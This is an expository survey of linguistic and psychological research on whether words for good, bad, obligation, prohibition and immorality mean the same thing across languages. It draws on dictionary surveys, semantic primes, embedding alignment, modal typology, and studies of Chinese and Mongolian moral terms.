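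The two methods give different results for "cruel". Only six of the 12 languages had a definition that clearly used the word to describe people, but Wood found a match for the group "cruel, ruthless, vindictive" in nine of 13. Some of this difference may be real agreement that the English definitions hid, and some may arise because a group of words is easier to match than a single word. A language with a word only for vindictive people would count as a match, even though someone who takes revenge on an enemy may be vindictive without being cruel.

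It also relies more on judgment. A second rater classified a random sample of 380 definitions and chose the same group as the first rater only 64 percent of the time. For the most widespread concepts, the second rater saw definitions that Wood had already picked out as the clearest matches, which may have made agreement easier.

Short dictionaries are also a problem, since languages whose dictionaries had more entries about people matched more of the 100 groups, with a correlation of 0.84. But some gaps reflect the language itself. Gurven, who had worked with the Tsimane for almost two decades, asked native speakers about 24 concepts that were common elsewhere but missing from their dictionary. None of the 24 had a single-word equivalent in Tsimane, and 12 had no adequate translation at all.

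Another difficulty is that missionaries compiled some of these dictionaries. The Tsimane word *juchaj* means a bad thing that someone does, but Wood and colleagues report that a missionary dictionary extended it to the Christian concept of sin. Missionaries had strong reasons to find or create words for sin but little reason to change the word for "lazy", so dictionaries may be least reliable for words about wrongdoing, which matter most here.

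Wood and colleagues suggest that words for stinginess are widespread because small societies depend on sharing food and work. If so, need shapes these words, as it seems to shape color and kinship terms. Communities could still share the concept of stinginess while disagreeing considerably about who is stingy. A hunter who keeps half the meat might be generous in one community and stingy in another, depending on what hunters there owe their relatives.

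### "Good" and "bad" as semantic primes

The linguists Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard make a stronger claim about "good" and "bad": that the two meanings are the same in every language. They have spent decades looking for semantic primes, meanings that are too simple to define and that every language can express. Their proposed list is called the natural semantic metalanguage, and they use it to define all other words. Wierzbicka (2021), in *"Semantic Primitives", fifty years later*, describes how the list grew from 14 primes in 1972 to 65 in 2014, where it has stayed apart from one replacement. GOOD and BAD are on it. (Linguists in the program write primes in capitals to distinguish them from English words.)

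A candidate prime has to pass two tests. The first is that nobody can define it in simpler terms without going in a circle. For example, defining "good" as "what people approve of" looks circular, because "approve" seems to mean something like "think that something is good". Researchers look for simpler, non-circular definitions by trial and error, so a prime is a meaning they have not yet managed to break down.

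The second test is whether every language can express the meaning with a distinct word, part of a word or fixed phrase. One word may express two primes if the grammar around it shows which is meant. Testing this properly requires people who know a language well to check whether a candidate's supposed equivalent can be used in the same basic sentences, such as "someone did something bad", with the same meaning.

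"Right" and "wrong" are not on the list because, in Wierzbicka's view, English speakers built them from simpler ideas over a particular history. People can condemn an act without them, as in one of the principles she drafts for a global code of ethics: "It is bad if people want to do bad things to other people." She treats "fair" the same way. German speakers borrowed the English word because it expressed a concept new to them, and they could learn it because they already had the simpler ideas it contains. A true prime couldn't be borrowed like this, because learners would have nothing simpler to build it from.

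This doesn't necessarily conflict with the dictionary survey, in which "right" and "wrong" occurred in 11 of 12 languages, because a lexicographer who writes "wrong" may be translating a word that means "incorrect" or simply "bad to do". Settling the matter would require checking how speakers use each word, not just counting definitions.

Critics have concentrated on the second test. The linguist Ken Hale accepted that people everywhere share a set of basic concepts but doubted that every language has words for all of them, since "concepts do not have to have names to be real". Nicholas Evans doubts that all languages share the complete set. He thinks there may be a solid core of primes common to all languages, and others that only some languages have.

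The main dispute is about PART. Linguists who study Warlpiri, an Australian language, say it has no word for "part". Wierzbicka replies that speakers can say a body "has" many "things", such as a head, arms and legs, and that in this context the words mean the body has parts. Critics aren't satisfied, because similar wording in Miskitu, a Central American language, can also describe things that aren't parts. Hale observed that Miskitu speakers can define the liver as a thing of the body, but can also call an intestinal worm a thing of the stomach. Wierzbicka answers that a longer sentence removes the ambiguity by specifying things that all human bodies have, which include the liver but not the worm.

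This argument resembles hers about Polish words for the hand and has the same weakness. If a language can pass by using an ordinary word in a suitable context, it is hard to see how any language could fail. The objection matters less for GOOD and BAD, since the dictionaries suggest that most languages have everyday words for them and don't need a special construction. Even the cultural psychologist Richard Shweder, a prominent critic of the idea that all people think alike, came to accept that both are universal.

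Goodness could be indefinable without being natural in David Lewis's sense. Lewis started from physics, whereas Wierzbicka starts from what people can explain to each other. "Good" could be maximally simple for human speakers without corresponding to anything simple in the world. Simplicity for humans would be enough for people to learn each other's words for "good" easily, but a nonhuman learner might not find the concept simple.

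Grammar provides a separate reason to think that "good" and "bad" are basic. Some languages have only a handful of adjectives and use nouns or verbs for most other qualities. The linguist R. M. W. Dixon found in *Where Have All the Adjectives Gone?* that these small sets tend to cover size, age, color and value. The standard example is Igbo, a language of Nigeria with about eight adjectives, which mean large, small, new, old, black, white, good and bad. Words for virtues and vices are much less likely to be in such a set.

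Dixon's finding rests on how "good" and "bad" differ from other words within a language, so it doesn't depend on which English word a lexicographer chose. But it concerns which parts of speech languages use for which meanings. A language with no adjectives can express "good" with a verb, and a language with only eight adjectives can express "cruel" with a noun. The finding suggests that speakers everywhere often need to call things good or bad, but it gives little evidence about whether they mean the same thing by it.

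### How closely translations match

Researchers can test whether translations mean the same thing by comparing how people use them in writing. *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compares 1,010 meanings in 41 languages from 10 families. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers calculated from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. Each language has its own embeddings, calculated from its edition of Wikipedia.

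They could not compare these numbers directly across languages, because each set has its own coordinates. Instead they compared each word's neighbors. Suppose $s_i(c,n)$ is how similar the words for meanings $c$ and $n$ are in language $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of the 100 meanings closest to $c$ in that language. The alignment of $c$ between languages $i$ and $j$ is

$$a_{ij}(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\underset{n \in N_i}{\mathrm{corr}}\big(s_i(c,n),\, s_j(c,n)\big) + \underset{n \in N_j}{\mathrm{corr}}\big(s_i(c,n),\, s_j(c,n)\big)\right]$$

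The first correlation is high if the meanings closest to $c$ in language $i$ are close to it in language $j$ to a similar degree. The second correlation uses the meanings closest to $c$ in language $j$ and compares them with language $i$.

Words for numbers, times and close relatives had the highest alignment, with many scoring between 0.49 and 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "feather" 0.12. Even English compared with itself, using two different collections of text, averaged 0.53, so a perfect score isn't a realistic standard.

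Thompson and colleagues grouped the meanings into 21 domains, including "emotions and values", which had the seventh-lowest average alignment, a little below "social and political relations" and "the body". This is the only large comparison of its kind with a category for values. However, the category mixes words for feelings with words for judging conduct, and the main results don't separate out "good" or "bad", so they don't show that moral words in particular match badly.

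An evaluative word can score badly even if speakers of the two languages agree completely about which things it describes. Thompson and colleagues discuss one example, "beautiful", in detail. In English texts, its closest neighbors include "colorful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. The French translations of these words are much farther from *beau*, at 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. The closest neighbors of *beau* include the words for brother, father and son, probably because *beau-frère* means "brother-in-law" and *beau-père* means "father-in-law".

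The scores contain some information about meaning, since they correlated with people's judgments of how well words translate between Dutch and English (0.33) and between Japanese and English (0.29). The correlations are modest, so the score for any single word could be far off.

Languages also had higher alignment if their speakers had more similar cultures, even after the researchers controlled for geography and shared ancestry. The relationship was strongest for words about food, time, animals and the body. For emotion words it was among the weakest and could have been due to chance. Emotion vocabulary may depend less on the customs covered by the study's cultural database, such as farming, marriage and settlement. The measure may also be too noisy in this domain to detect a relationship. Since the languages all come from a word list for northern Eurasia, the study can't show how much moral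 vocabulary varies worldwide.

### Concrete and abstract words

Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, found evidence that words for visible things match better across languages than words like "justice". Many people would expect this, because speakers everywhere can see the same dogs and feathers, but Thompson and colleagues found no sign of it. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues compared 35 languages from 11 families and sorted up to 10,000 words into ten groups, from the most abstract to the most concrete. The more concrete the group, the more similar the distances between its words were across languages, with a correlation of 0.82.

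That figure describes averages for ten large groups, so it doesn't mean that concreteness predicts how well an individual word will match. Abstract words are also harder to translate, and Lewis and colleagues used Google Translate to compare Wikipedias, so bad translations could make abstract words look more variable than they are.

A second set of texts avoids this problem because it was all written in English and needed no translation. It consists of 38,500 English test essays by learners from the same 35 language backgrounds, who all chose from the same 28 questions. Concrete words again matched better, with a correlation of 0.78. Writers seem to carry over some associations from their first language, and these were more noticeable in essays with low marks.

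The two teams probably disagree because they measured different things. Thompson's team compared each word only with its 100 closest neighbors, while Lewis's team compared it with words from across the vocabulary. Lewis's team found that words on the same topic had similar relations to each other in most languages, but that relations between topics varied much more. For example, "earth" might be close to "sun", and "sacred" to "deity", in most languages, while the strength of the connection between astronomy and religion varies.

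Lewis and colleagues report no separate results for evaluative words, but they give "injustice" as an example of an abstract word. Their results therefore give some reason to expect that moral words match less well across languages than words for food or body parts. If moral words also follow the general pattern for topics, words like "honest", "generous" and "kind" would relate to each other in similar ways across languages, while their links with religion, family or cleanliness would differ. The dictionaries provide slight evidence of such links. In several of the 12 languages, Saucier and colleagues found that the word for "dirty" can also mean disgusting, and sometimes impure or obscene.

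### Emotion words and the size of vocabularies

Researchers have compared emotion words across more languages than any other part of evaluative vocabulary. In the 2019 study of 2,474 languages mentioned earlier, Joshua Jackson and colleagues looked at colexification, which is when a language uses one word for two concepts. If many languages have one word for two emotions, their speakers probably see the emotions as similar. The researchers mapped which of 24 emotion concepts share words in each of 20 language families.

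The maps differed considerably. Anger was linked most closely with envy in one family from the Caucasus, but with hate, pride and the meaning "bad" in the Austronesian family, which stretches from Madagascar to Polynesia. In every family, though, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and how much an emotion arouses the body best explained which emotions shared a word. Pleasant feelings tend to share words with other pleasant feelings.

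This agrees with much older research by the psychologist Charles Osgood, who had speakers of many languages rate a wide range of things on scales such as strong to weak and fast to slow. Their ratings differed most along a dimension that ran from good to bad. Both results suggest that a broad division between positive and negative is common to human languages, but neither concerns which actions are permissible. Revenge can be pleasant and still be wrong, so speakers of different languages could divide feelings in the same way and still classify conduct differently.

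Colexification is also a coarse measure of meaning. An alignment measure that Thompson and colleagues built from it explained less than a sixth as much of the variation in Dutch and English speakers' judgments of translations as their text-based measure did. Colexification can show that languages rarely use one word for both joy and grief, but not whether a word for shame in one language covers the same occasions as its translation in another, which is closer to what we need to know about value words.

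Researchers can also use dictionaries to measure how much vocabulary a language devotes to a topic. In *A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), Temuulen Khishigsuren and colleagues analyzed 1,574 bilingual dictionaries covering 616 languages. They checked 163 earlier claims that a particular language has many words for something, as Mongolian does for horses, and confirmed 147. Their main examples are concepts such as snow, horses and smells, and they didn't test whether value words match across languages.

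The same method could identify communities with an unusually large vocabulary for shame or honor. That would be evidence of what people there often discuss, though the Yana words for eyes and vision show that such evidence isn't conclusive. The method would not establish where the boundaries of the shame or honor words lie.

### Do everyday words pick out psychological kinds?

In *The lexical fallacy in emotion research* (2020), the anthropologist Alan Fiske warns psychologists against assuming that an everyday word like "anger" names a single thing in the mind, as many readers of these studies will be tempted to do. Everyday words have vague and shifting meanings, one word can cover several mental states, and words in different languages rarely correspond exactly. A researcher who studies "anger" around the world is therefore using a category taken from English. Fiske prefers to define a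 state by what causes it and what it leads people to do, and then give it a technical name.

The surveys contain some good examples for him. In most of the 12 languages, Saucier and colleagues found a word that means both "jealous" and "envious", which many English speakers distinguish. Wood and colleagues describe research on the Rarámuri of Mexico, who have one word for shame and guilt but distinguish the two experiences in the same way as people whose languages have two words. A dictionary alone would not have shown this distinction. A widespread word is therefore weak evidence for a single psychological kind, and a missing word is weak evidence that people lack a concept.

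Fiske's warning applies most strongly to studies that started from a list of meanings based on English. Goldberg's synonym groups came from English adjectives, and the emotion study began with a fixed list of concepts that have English labels. If another language makes distinctions among feelings or faults that English doesn't, these methods won't detect them. The container study had the same problem.

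The objection that the list is biased has less force against the finding that languages separate good from bad and pleasant from unpleasant. A biased list could hide other distinctions, but it can't easily explain why unrelated languages so often make these two. Dixon's small sets of adjectives are especially hard to explain by bias, because nobody chose them with English in mind.

Even so, "good" might not name one kind of thing. People use it for ripe fruit, skilled hunters and generous neighbors, and liking a fruit may have little in common psychologically with admiring a neighbor. If so, the word is widespread because people everywhere need a general term of praise, and a learner that knew the word would still have to learn separately what each community praises in food, work and conduct.

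## Field elicitation of words for obligation, permission and prohibition

Researchers have an agreed set of scenes for studying modal words such as *must*, *may* and *can't*, which express what is required, allowed or possible, though they have none for words like "cruel". Each scene is a short story in which only one kind of claim makes sense. Fieldworkers ask speakers which words fit which stories to learn how a language divides a small grid of meanings, much as color researchers do with chips. Languages divide the grid in quite different ways, but some combinations of meanings rarely occur in a single word. Several unrelated languages have a special word for prohibition.

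### Force and flavor

Linguists sort modal meanings along two dimensions, force and flavor. Force is the strength of the claim. Flavor is what the claim depends on, such as what somebody knows, what the rules allow or what a goal requires. English can express all nine combinations in this table.

| | What is known | What rules allow | What goals require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It may be raining. | You may have a cookie. | You can take the bus to get to the shops. |
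| Weak necessity | They should be home by now. | You ought to wear formal clothes. | You should take the bus if you want to save time. |
| Strong necessity | It must be raining. | You must upload your homework as a PDF. | You have to take the main road to get to the city. |

A list of every outfit that a host's rules allow at a party shows how the forces differ. You may wear a hat if at least one outfit on the list includes a hat, and you must wear shoes if every outfit includes shoes. If the host would like formal clothes but doesn't insist, you ought to wear them but don't have to. On a common analysis, *ought* works like *must* but applies to a shorter list, here only the outfits the host prefers. Flavor determines what goes on the full list. For "It must be raining", that list contains the situations that fit the speaker's evidence.

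The linguist Jozina Vander Klok wrote a questionnaire of stories that each isolate one combination. Anne Mucha, James Engels and colleagues used an adapted version with speakers of 23 languages and reported the results in *Proceedings of TripleA 10*, edited by Lecavelier, Geick and colleagues (2024). In one story, Ben can't walk because he has sprained his ankle, and nobody is forbidding him to walk. Without that second detail, a speaker might reasonably choose a word for prohibition.

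The speaker first translates an English sentence that fits the story. The fieldworker can then ask whether other sentences would also be acceptable there, because a translation shows that a word can express a meaning but not that other words can't. Fieldworkers can leave a word's cell in the grid empty only if speakers reject the word in that story.

### How languages fill the grid

English modals usually have a fixed force and a flexible flavor. *May* always expresses possibility, but the possibility can depend on evidence or on permission. Hacquard reports that one survey covered more than 200 languages, and in about half of them the same words can express claims about what is known and other kinds of claims.

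St'át'imcets, a Salish language of British Columbia, does the reverse. Its word *k'a* always concerns what the speaker can infer, but it has no fixed force. A patient whose tests all come back negative can use it to conclude that a headache must come from worrying, and someone who notices that a man's car is missing can use it to suggest that maybe he has left. In Washo, a language of the western United States, the modal *-eʔ* fixes neither force nor flavor, so it can mean *must* or *may*, based on either rules or evidence. Paciran Javanese, at the other extreme, has separate words for what must be true given the evidence (*mesthi*), what is allowed (*oleh*) and what circumstances make possible (*iso*).

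The Washo word doesn't show that its speakers confuse obligations with permissions, any more than *ruka* shows that Russians confuse hands with arms. Some of the apparent flexibility may also come from translation. *A semantic universal for modality* (Steinert-Threlkeld, Imel and Guo, 2023) describes Amy Rose Deal's analysis of Nez Perce, another language of the western United States. Deal argues that a word that seems to mean both *may* and *must* expresses only possibility. Because the language has no stronger counterpart, speakers use this word when a linguist asks them to translate *must*.

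### A universal about modal words

In 2008 Fabrice Nauze studied six unrelated languages and proposed that a modal word can vary in force or in flavor but never in both. The Washo word breaks this rule, as does a verb in Koryak, a language of northeastern Russia. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker universal, that force and flavor vary independently. If a word can express two combinations, it can also express the two that result from swapping their forces. The meaning of a word $m$ is then just a set of forces combined with a set of flavors:

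$$\text{meaning}(m) = \text{forces}(m) \times \text{flavors}(m)$$

They made up the word *mighst* to show what this rules out. It means *might* when the claim depends on evidence and *must* when it depends on rules.

| *mighst* | What is known | What rules allow | What goals require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | yes | no | no |
| Strong necessity | no | yes | no |

The two cells marked "yes" are diagonally opposite, so under the universal the word would also have to cover the other two corners of the square. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues show that, with a suitable definition of "between", the universal amounts to requiring modal meanings to be convex.

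The six cells in this table allow $2^6 - 1 = 63$ possible word meanings. Nauze's rule permits 17 of them. The newer universal permits $(2^2 - 1)(2^3 - 1) = 21$, so it still excludes two thirds of the 63.

It is probably a strong tendency rather than a strict law. Linglib's *Cross-Linguistic Modal Typology*, a computer encoding of modal words from ten languages, lists exceptions in Greek and Dutch. The Greek verb *prepei* can express necessity of all three flavors in the data, but possibility only when the claim depends on evidence. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues had already suggested a weaker version in case such words turned up: a word that covers two diagonal cells must also cover at least one of the other two corners. *Prepei* and the Dutch exception both satisfy this version, but it excludes only 18 of the 63 meanings.

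### Are modal vocabularies efficient?

In *An Efficient Communication Analysis of Modal Typology*, Imel, Guo and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) tested whether the trade-off between complexity and informativeness could explain the universal. They measured a word's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that defines it. *May* takes three terms (possible, and based on evidence or rules), while a word like *mighst* takes four (possible and based on evidence, or necessary and based on rules).

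In their main measure of informativeness, a listener gets half a point for guessing the right force and half a point for the right flavor. Someone who hears *may* and guesses between its two flavors always gets the force right, so the average score is 0.75. Someone who hears *mighst* and guesses wrong gets both wrong, so the average is 0.5. *Mighst* is therefore less useful than *may*, as well as harder to define.

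Imel and colleagues compared the modal vocabularies of 27 languages from 17 families with over 32,000 vocabularies that they generated by computer. They had three main results:

- Every vocabulary on the frontier contained only words that obey the universal.
- The larger the share of such words in a vocabulary, the closer it tended to be to the frontier (a correlation of 0.54).
- The real vocabularies were closer to the frontier on average, scoring 0.937 for efficiency compared with 0.776 for the whole sample.

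The first two results partly reflect how the researchers measured complexity. Their formulas are shorter for meanings that separate neatly into forces and flavors, which are the meanings the universal permits. All three results held in eight versions of the analysis with different assumptions about need, listeners and scoring, but not under every alternative definition of efficiency the researchers tried.

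The third result doesn't depend on the universal, but random vocabularies are a fairly weak comparison, as with the shuffled container names. In an earlier version of the paper, Imel and colleagues noted that none of the 27 languages was fully efficient. Mandarin, for example, has ten modal words that cover only four distinct meanings on the grid. They suspect that these apparent synonyms differ in ways the grid is too coarse to capture.

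The researchers also used English-language news articles to estimate how often speakers of all 27 languages need to express each meaning. In those articles, modal verbs expressed obligation six times as often as permission. The ratio might be very different in conversation between parents and children. This matters less because the results were similar when the researchers assumed that speakers need all six meanings equally often.

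### Words for prohibition

In logic, one can define obligation and prohibition in terms of permission. If $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is allowed and $\Box p$ means that $p$ is required, then

$$\Box p = \neg \Diamond \neg p \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \text{ is forbidden} = \neg \Diamond p = \Box \neg p$$

A language with words for "allowed" and "not" can express a prohibition without a special word for it, as English does with *not allowed*. It can express "not required" in the same way. But Mucha and colleagues found that languages treat these two meanings differently. All 23 languages they studied combine a modal with a separate negation marker to say that someone doesn't have to do something. Eight of them have another way to express at least some kinds of impossibility.

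| How the language expresses impossibility | Languages |
|---|---|
| One word for impossibility of every flavor | Basque, Turkish |
| A special word for prohibition only | Hausa, Hebrew, Hungarian, Russian, Thai |
| Negation with no visible modal, for prohibition only | Kîîtharaka |
| Negation plus a modal | Akan, Cantonese, Dutch, Farsi, Greek, Hindi, Igbo, Japanese, Khmer, Korean, Mapudungun, Spanish, Tagalog, Telugu, Vietnamese |

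A Hausa speaker used *kada* to translate a hospital rule that visitors mustn't stay after six. The same speaker rejected *kada* in a story where Ben can't be at home because he always goes swimming at that hour.

Uegaki, Mucha and colleagues (2023), in *Deontic priority in the lexicalization of impossibility modals*, propose that this pattern is general. On their account, if a word can express impossibility of any kind, it can express prohibition. So a language could have a word for prohibition alone, but not one for physical impossibility alone.

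This claim can be tested only in the seven languages that have a single word for impossibility. Suppose that such a word is equally likely to cover any combination of three groups of flavors (evidence, rules, and everything else). Four of the seven possible combinations include rules, so the probability that all seven words cover prohibition is $(4/7)^7$, or about 2 percent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the combinations may not be equally likely, and Hausa and Hebrew belong to the same family. One clear exception in another language would refute the strict version of the claim.

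Practical need might explain why prohibition is special, though logic can't. Someone who misunderstands a prohibition may get hurt or hurt somebody else, so speakers have a strong reason to make prohibitions clear. The other meaning of *kada* fits this idea, because there too the speaker wants to prevent something. It can mean "lest", as in "I hid lest the boy follow me."

Uegaki and colleagues' computer model of efficient communication accounts for the pattern if they add a bias that gives extra value to communicating deontic meanings correctly. Without independent evidence for this bias, the model mostly shows that languages would favor prohibition if their speakers did. *Lexicalization, compositionality, and communicative efficiency* (Uegaki, Mucha and Engels 2024) describes two kinds of experiment meant to provide that evidence. One uses ratings to justify the size of the bias. The other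 has pairs of people learn an artificial language and communicate with it, to test whether the pattern emerges when they need to be both brief and accurate. The ratings would be most persuasive if they came from speakers of languages without a special word for prohibition, because having such a word might make prohibitions seem more important.

None of the 23 languages has a word for "not required", which makes this gap the more consistent finding. The linguist Laurence Horn explained a similar gap, the lack of a single word for "not all", by what listeners infer. Someone told that they may leave will usually assume that they don't have to, so *may* usually conveys "not required" without a separate word.

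### Building "ought" out of "must"

Many languages have no separate word for *ought*. Kai von Fintel and Sabine Iatridou found that Romance languages tend to express it by putting their word for *must* in the verb form they use for imaginary situations. In French, *tu dois partir* means "you must leave." *Tu devrais partir* puts the same verb in the conditional, the form used in sentences like "I would travel if I were rich." Word for word, it is closer to "you would have to leave", but it means "you ought to leave."

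The Romance languages could have inherited this pattern from a common source, so they count as little more than one case. German adds a similar ending to *soll* to make *sollte*, but this also changes which flavors the word can express. In Logoori, a Bantu language, *kwenya* alone expresses only strong necessity based on desires. With a suffix, it expresses weak necessity based on desires, goals, rules, evidence or circumstances. Siena Weingartz and Vera Hohaus, in another chapter of *Proceedings of TripleA 10*, argue that Afrikaans and Samoan do the reverse, deriving *must* from *ought*. The languages studied here vary less in whether they distinguish what is required from what is merely best than in whether they have a separate word for it.

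If *soll* and *sollte* counted as one word, German would be an exception to the universal. Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues count them as two because *sollte* has an extra ending. They apply the same rule to other languages, but the universal still depends partly on what counts as a word.

### What the grid leaves out

Mucha and colleagues interviewed one speaker of each language. All the speakers had a background in linguistics, and the interviews were in English. The sample therefore has much the same weaknesses as Berlin and Kay's original color data. Wataru Uegaki's team also supplied the data for 20 of the 27 languages in the efficiency study, so the findings about efficiency and prohibition are not independent. *Cross-linguistic dataset of force-flavor combinations in modal elements* makes data on 24 languages public, which should help others check these judgments with more speakers.

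Force is a good candidate for a convergent category, and perhaps one that nonhuman minds would share. It depends on whether something holds in all, some or none of the available options, and any agent that plans under constraints could use that distinction. But as with "good", two languages could fill the grid identically even if only one of their communities forbids eating pork.

The grid also has no separate column for moral rules, and the stories concern visiting hours, party clothes and motorcycle helmets. English speakers use "mustn't" in both "You mustn't stay after six" and "You mustn't torture animals", but this doesn't show whether they think of these as the same kind of rule. Linguists often use even broader groups. Kaufmann (2026) explains that claims based on rules, goals and desires all concern choosing the best options, and that some researchers use "deontic" for all three.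 A word that a linguist labels deontic may therefore express a duty, practical advice or a wish.

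## Experiments on words translated as "moral"

Psychologists have tested in two ways whether people treat moral rules as a separate kind of rule, which the grid of modal meanings can't show. Some ask people what their word for "immoral" covers. Others describe an act without using the word and ask whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it. Chinese and Mongolian speakers give quite different examples of "immoral" acts than Americans do. But nearly all the participants in these studies condemn unprovoked harm, whatever word they use for it.

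### "Immoral" acts in Chinese and English

In *Immorality East and West*, Buchtel, Guan and colleagues (2015) asked about 600 university students in Vancouver, Melbourne, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing to complete the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" Students in the three Chinese cities saw the sentence in Chinese, with *mei daode* for "immoral". (The researchers' later studies used the closely related *bu daode*.) In Vancouver and Melbourne the most common example was stealing, followed by harming others. In Shanghai it was littering, followed by spitting in the street. Killing was among the ten most common examples in both Western cities, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it.

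The researchers sorted the examples into 46 categories and compared how often each category came up in each city. Vancouver and Melbourne matched closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Shanghai and Beijing matched less well (0.46), and Vancouver and Shanghai hardly at all (0.07).

The first examples people think of don't show everything a word covers. Buchtel and colleagues therefore chose 26 acts from the answers in all five cities and asked 480 new students to label each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". For some of these acts, the table shows the percentage of students who chose "immoral".

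| Act | Canada and Australia | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a person | 81 | 75 | 42 |
| Stealing | 83 | 72 | 56 |
| Cheating on a spouse | 83 | 92 | 79 |
| Betraying a friend | 68 | 80 | 79 |
| Being disrespectful to parents | 30 | 59 | 74 |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17 | 76 | 64 |
| Spitting in the street | 11 | 42 | 70 |

The Beijing students who didn't call killing immoral all called it wrong. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that these students see killing as a matter for the law. In the Confucian tradition, people show good character through everyday courtesy, and murder may be too extreme to count as a lapse in courtesy.

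Another possibility is that Chinese participants also judge by harm, but think spitting seriously harms society. To test this, the researchers asked 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese, about half of them recruited online rather than at a university, to rate how harmful and how uncivilized each act was. The two groups largely agreed about harm (a correlation of 0.80). Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral closely followed its harmfulness (0.92). Among the Chinese, it followed incivility (0.83) and was only weakly related to harm (0.27).

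Chinese participants' ratings of harm predict which acts Americans call immoral much better (0.77) than their judgments of which acts are *bu daode* do (0.24). The two groups largely agreed on which acts are harmful and differed mainly in what the word covers. They also disagreed about which acts are uncivilized (0.14), so the Chinese participants weren't just giving more weight to a shared standard of incivility.

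### Looking for a better translation

In *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) looked for another Chinese word that might be closer to "immoral". They first had about 350 people in the United States, China and Lithuania each list at least five acts. Some listed "immoral" acts and others "uncultured" ones (*bu wenming* in Mandarin). Of the 60 Americans who listed immoral acts, 49 included killing. Only one of the 57 Chinese participants who listed *bu daode* acts did so, while nearly half included being loud in public and nearly half included littering.

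Seven of the ten most common examples of *bu daode* were also among the ten most common examples of *bu wenming*. The American lists for immorality and bad manners had only stealing in common, and the Lithuanian lists shared three acts. Americans and Lithuanians therefore separate these concepts much more sharply than Chinese speakers separate the two Mandarin terms.

The researchers then tried two other Chinese terms with new participants. *Bu lunli*, which is close to "unethical", brought to mind insults, fights, adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents. Only stealing and adultery were both among its ten most common answers and on the American list of immoral acts. *Bu hefa*, which means "illegal", was a closer match to "immoral", since killing, stealing, cheating and rape were among the five most common answers for both.

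So the closest match for the American idea of immorality was a legal term. Dranseika and colleagues offer two explanations. The overlap could be a coincidence, since laws everywhere forbid the most extreme acts. Or it could reflect the history of Western morality, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe traced to the idea of divine law.

### A Mongolian word made to translate "morality"

Mongolian had no term for "morality" before the Soviet period. *Yos surtakhuun* began as a deliberate translation of the European idea, which reached Mongolia through Russian. *Yos* covers rules, customs and etiquette, and *surtakhuun* means roughly "things that have been taught". Someone surveying dictionaries would count the term as a match for the English word, but it matches only because it was created to do so.

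Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, asked 95 people, mostly university students, for examples of *yos surtakhuun* or its opposite. Respect was the most common example of *yos surtakhuun* (19 of 46 people), and disrespect was the most common example of its opposite (16 of 49). The next most common examples of the opposite were lying and being a burden to others, with eight mentions each, while only two people mentioned killing.

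The task came at the end of a longer questionnaire, and participants listed only about three acts each, so they may have left out much of what the term covers. The categories may also hide some agreement. A Mongolian friend told Berniūnas that lying is a way of showing disrespect, so a Mongolian and an American might condemn the same lie under different headings.

### A test that avoids the word

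In the 1970s the psychologist Elliot Turiel began to test whether young children distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, such as dress codes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes the usual procedure. A child hears about an act, such as pushing someone off a swing or wearing pajamas to school, and says whether it is wrong. The experimenter then asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal allowed it, and whether it would be wrong at another school or in another country. Turiel counts a judgment as moral if the child says yes to both questions, and as conventional if the child says no to both.

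By about age four, most children answer as Turiel predicted. They say that hitting is wrong everywhere, even if the principal allows it, but that wearing pajamas to school is fine if the school allows it. When asked why hitting is wrong, they usually mention the harm. Turiel concluded that moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, and that children distinguish them from other rules early in life.

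Critics replied that people in many places treat other matters as moral too. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared residents of a Hindu temple community in Bhubaneswar, India, with Americans in Chicago. The Indian participants considered it a serious moral offense for an eldest son to get a haircut and eat chicken the day after his father's death. Turiel's team answered that these participants believed the son's actions would keep his father's soul from salvation, and so thought they harmed the father. If so, both groups apply the same moral category but disagree about what causes harm.

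*Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) gave 266 students in Mongolia a version of Turiel's test and also asked them whether each act was harmful or unfair. Each student read two of twelve stories. In one, a bored man punches a stranger in the face for fun. Of the 43 students who read that story, 41 called the punch wrong, and 34 said it would still be wrong both if a trusted authority approved of it and in a country where everyone accepted it.

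Two of the stories were about etiquette, and many students treated these breaches as moral ones too. Eighteen of 41 gave the full moral pattern of answers for eating noodles with one's hands, and 23 of 41 for addressing a professor with the informal "you". Hidden beliefs about harm can't easily explain the noodle result, because 13 of the 17 students who gave the moral pattern and whose later answers were usable said the act was neither harmful nor unfair.

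In *Moralization East and West*, Berniūnas, Dranseika and Silius compared Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants. The Chinese participants were slightly more likely than the others to give moral answers about standard offenses such as harm and unfairness. The larger difference was over uncultured behavior, which the Chinese strongly moralized and the other two groups did not. This suggests that poor translation doesn't fully explain the results of the experiments on *bu daode*, because the difference remains when nobody uses the word.

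### Is morality a historical invention?

The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded in *Morality: A Historical Invention* (2018) that people everywhere have norms, but that only some cultures single out moral norms as a distinct kind. Machery bases this partly on Wierzbicka's claim that some languages have no word for "morality", arguing that if the moral domain were fundamental to human thinking, every language would mark it, as they all mark good and bad. An unpublished study provides some experimental support. According to Machery's report, quoted by Dranseika and colleagues, Americans drew a sharp line between moral and other norms, while Indian participants did not seem to.

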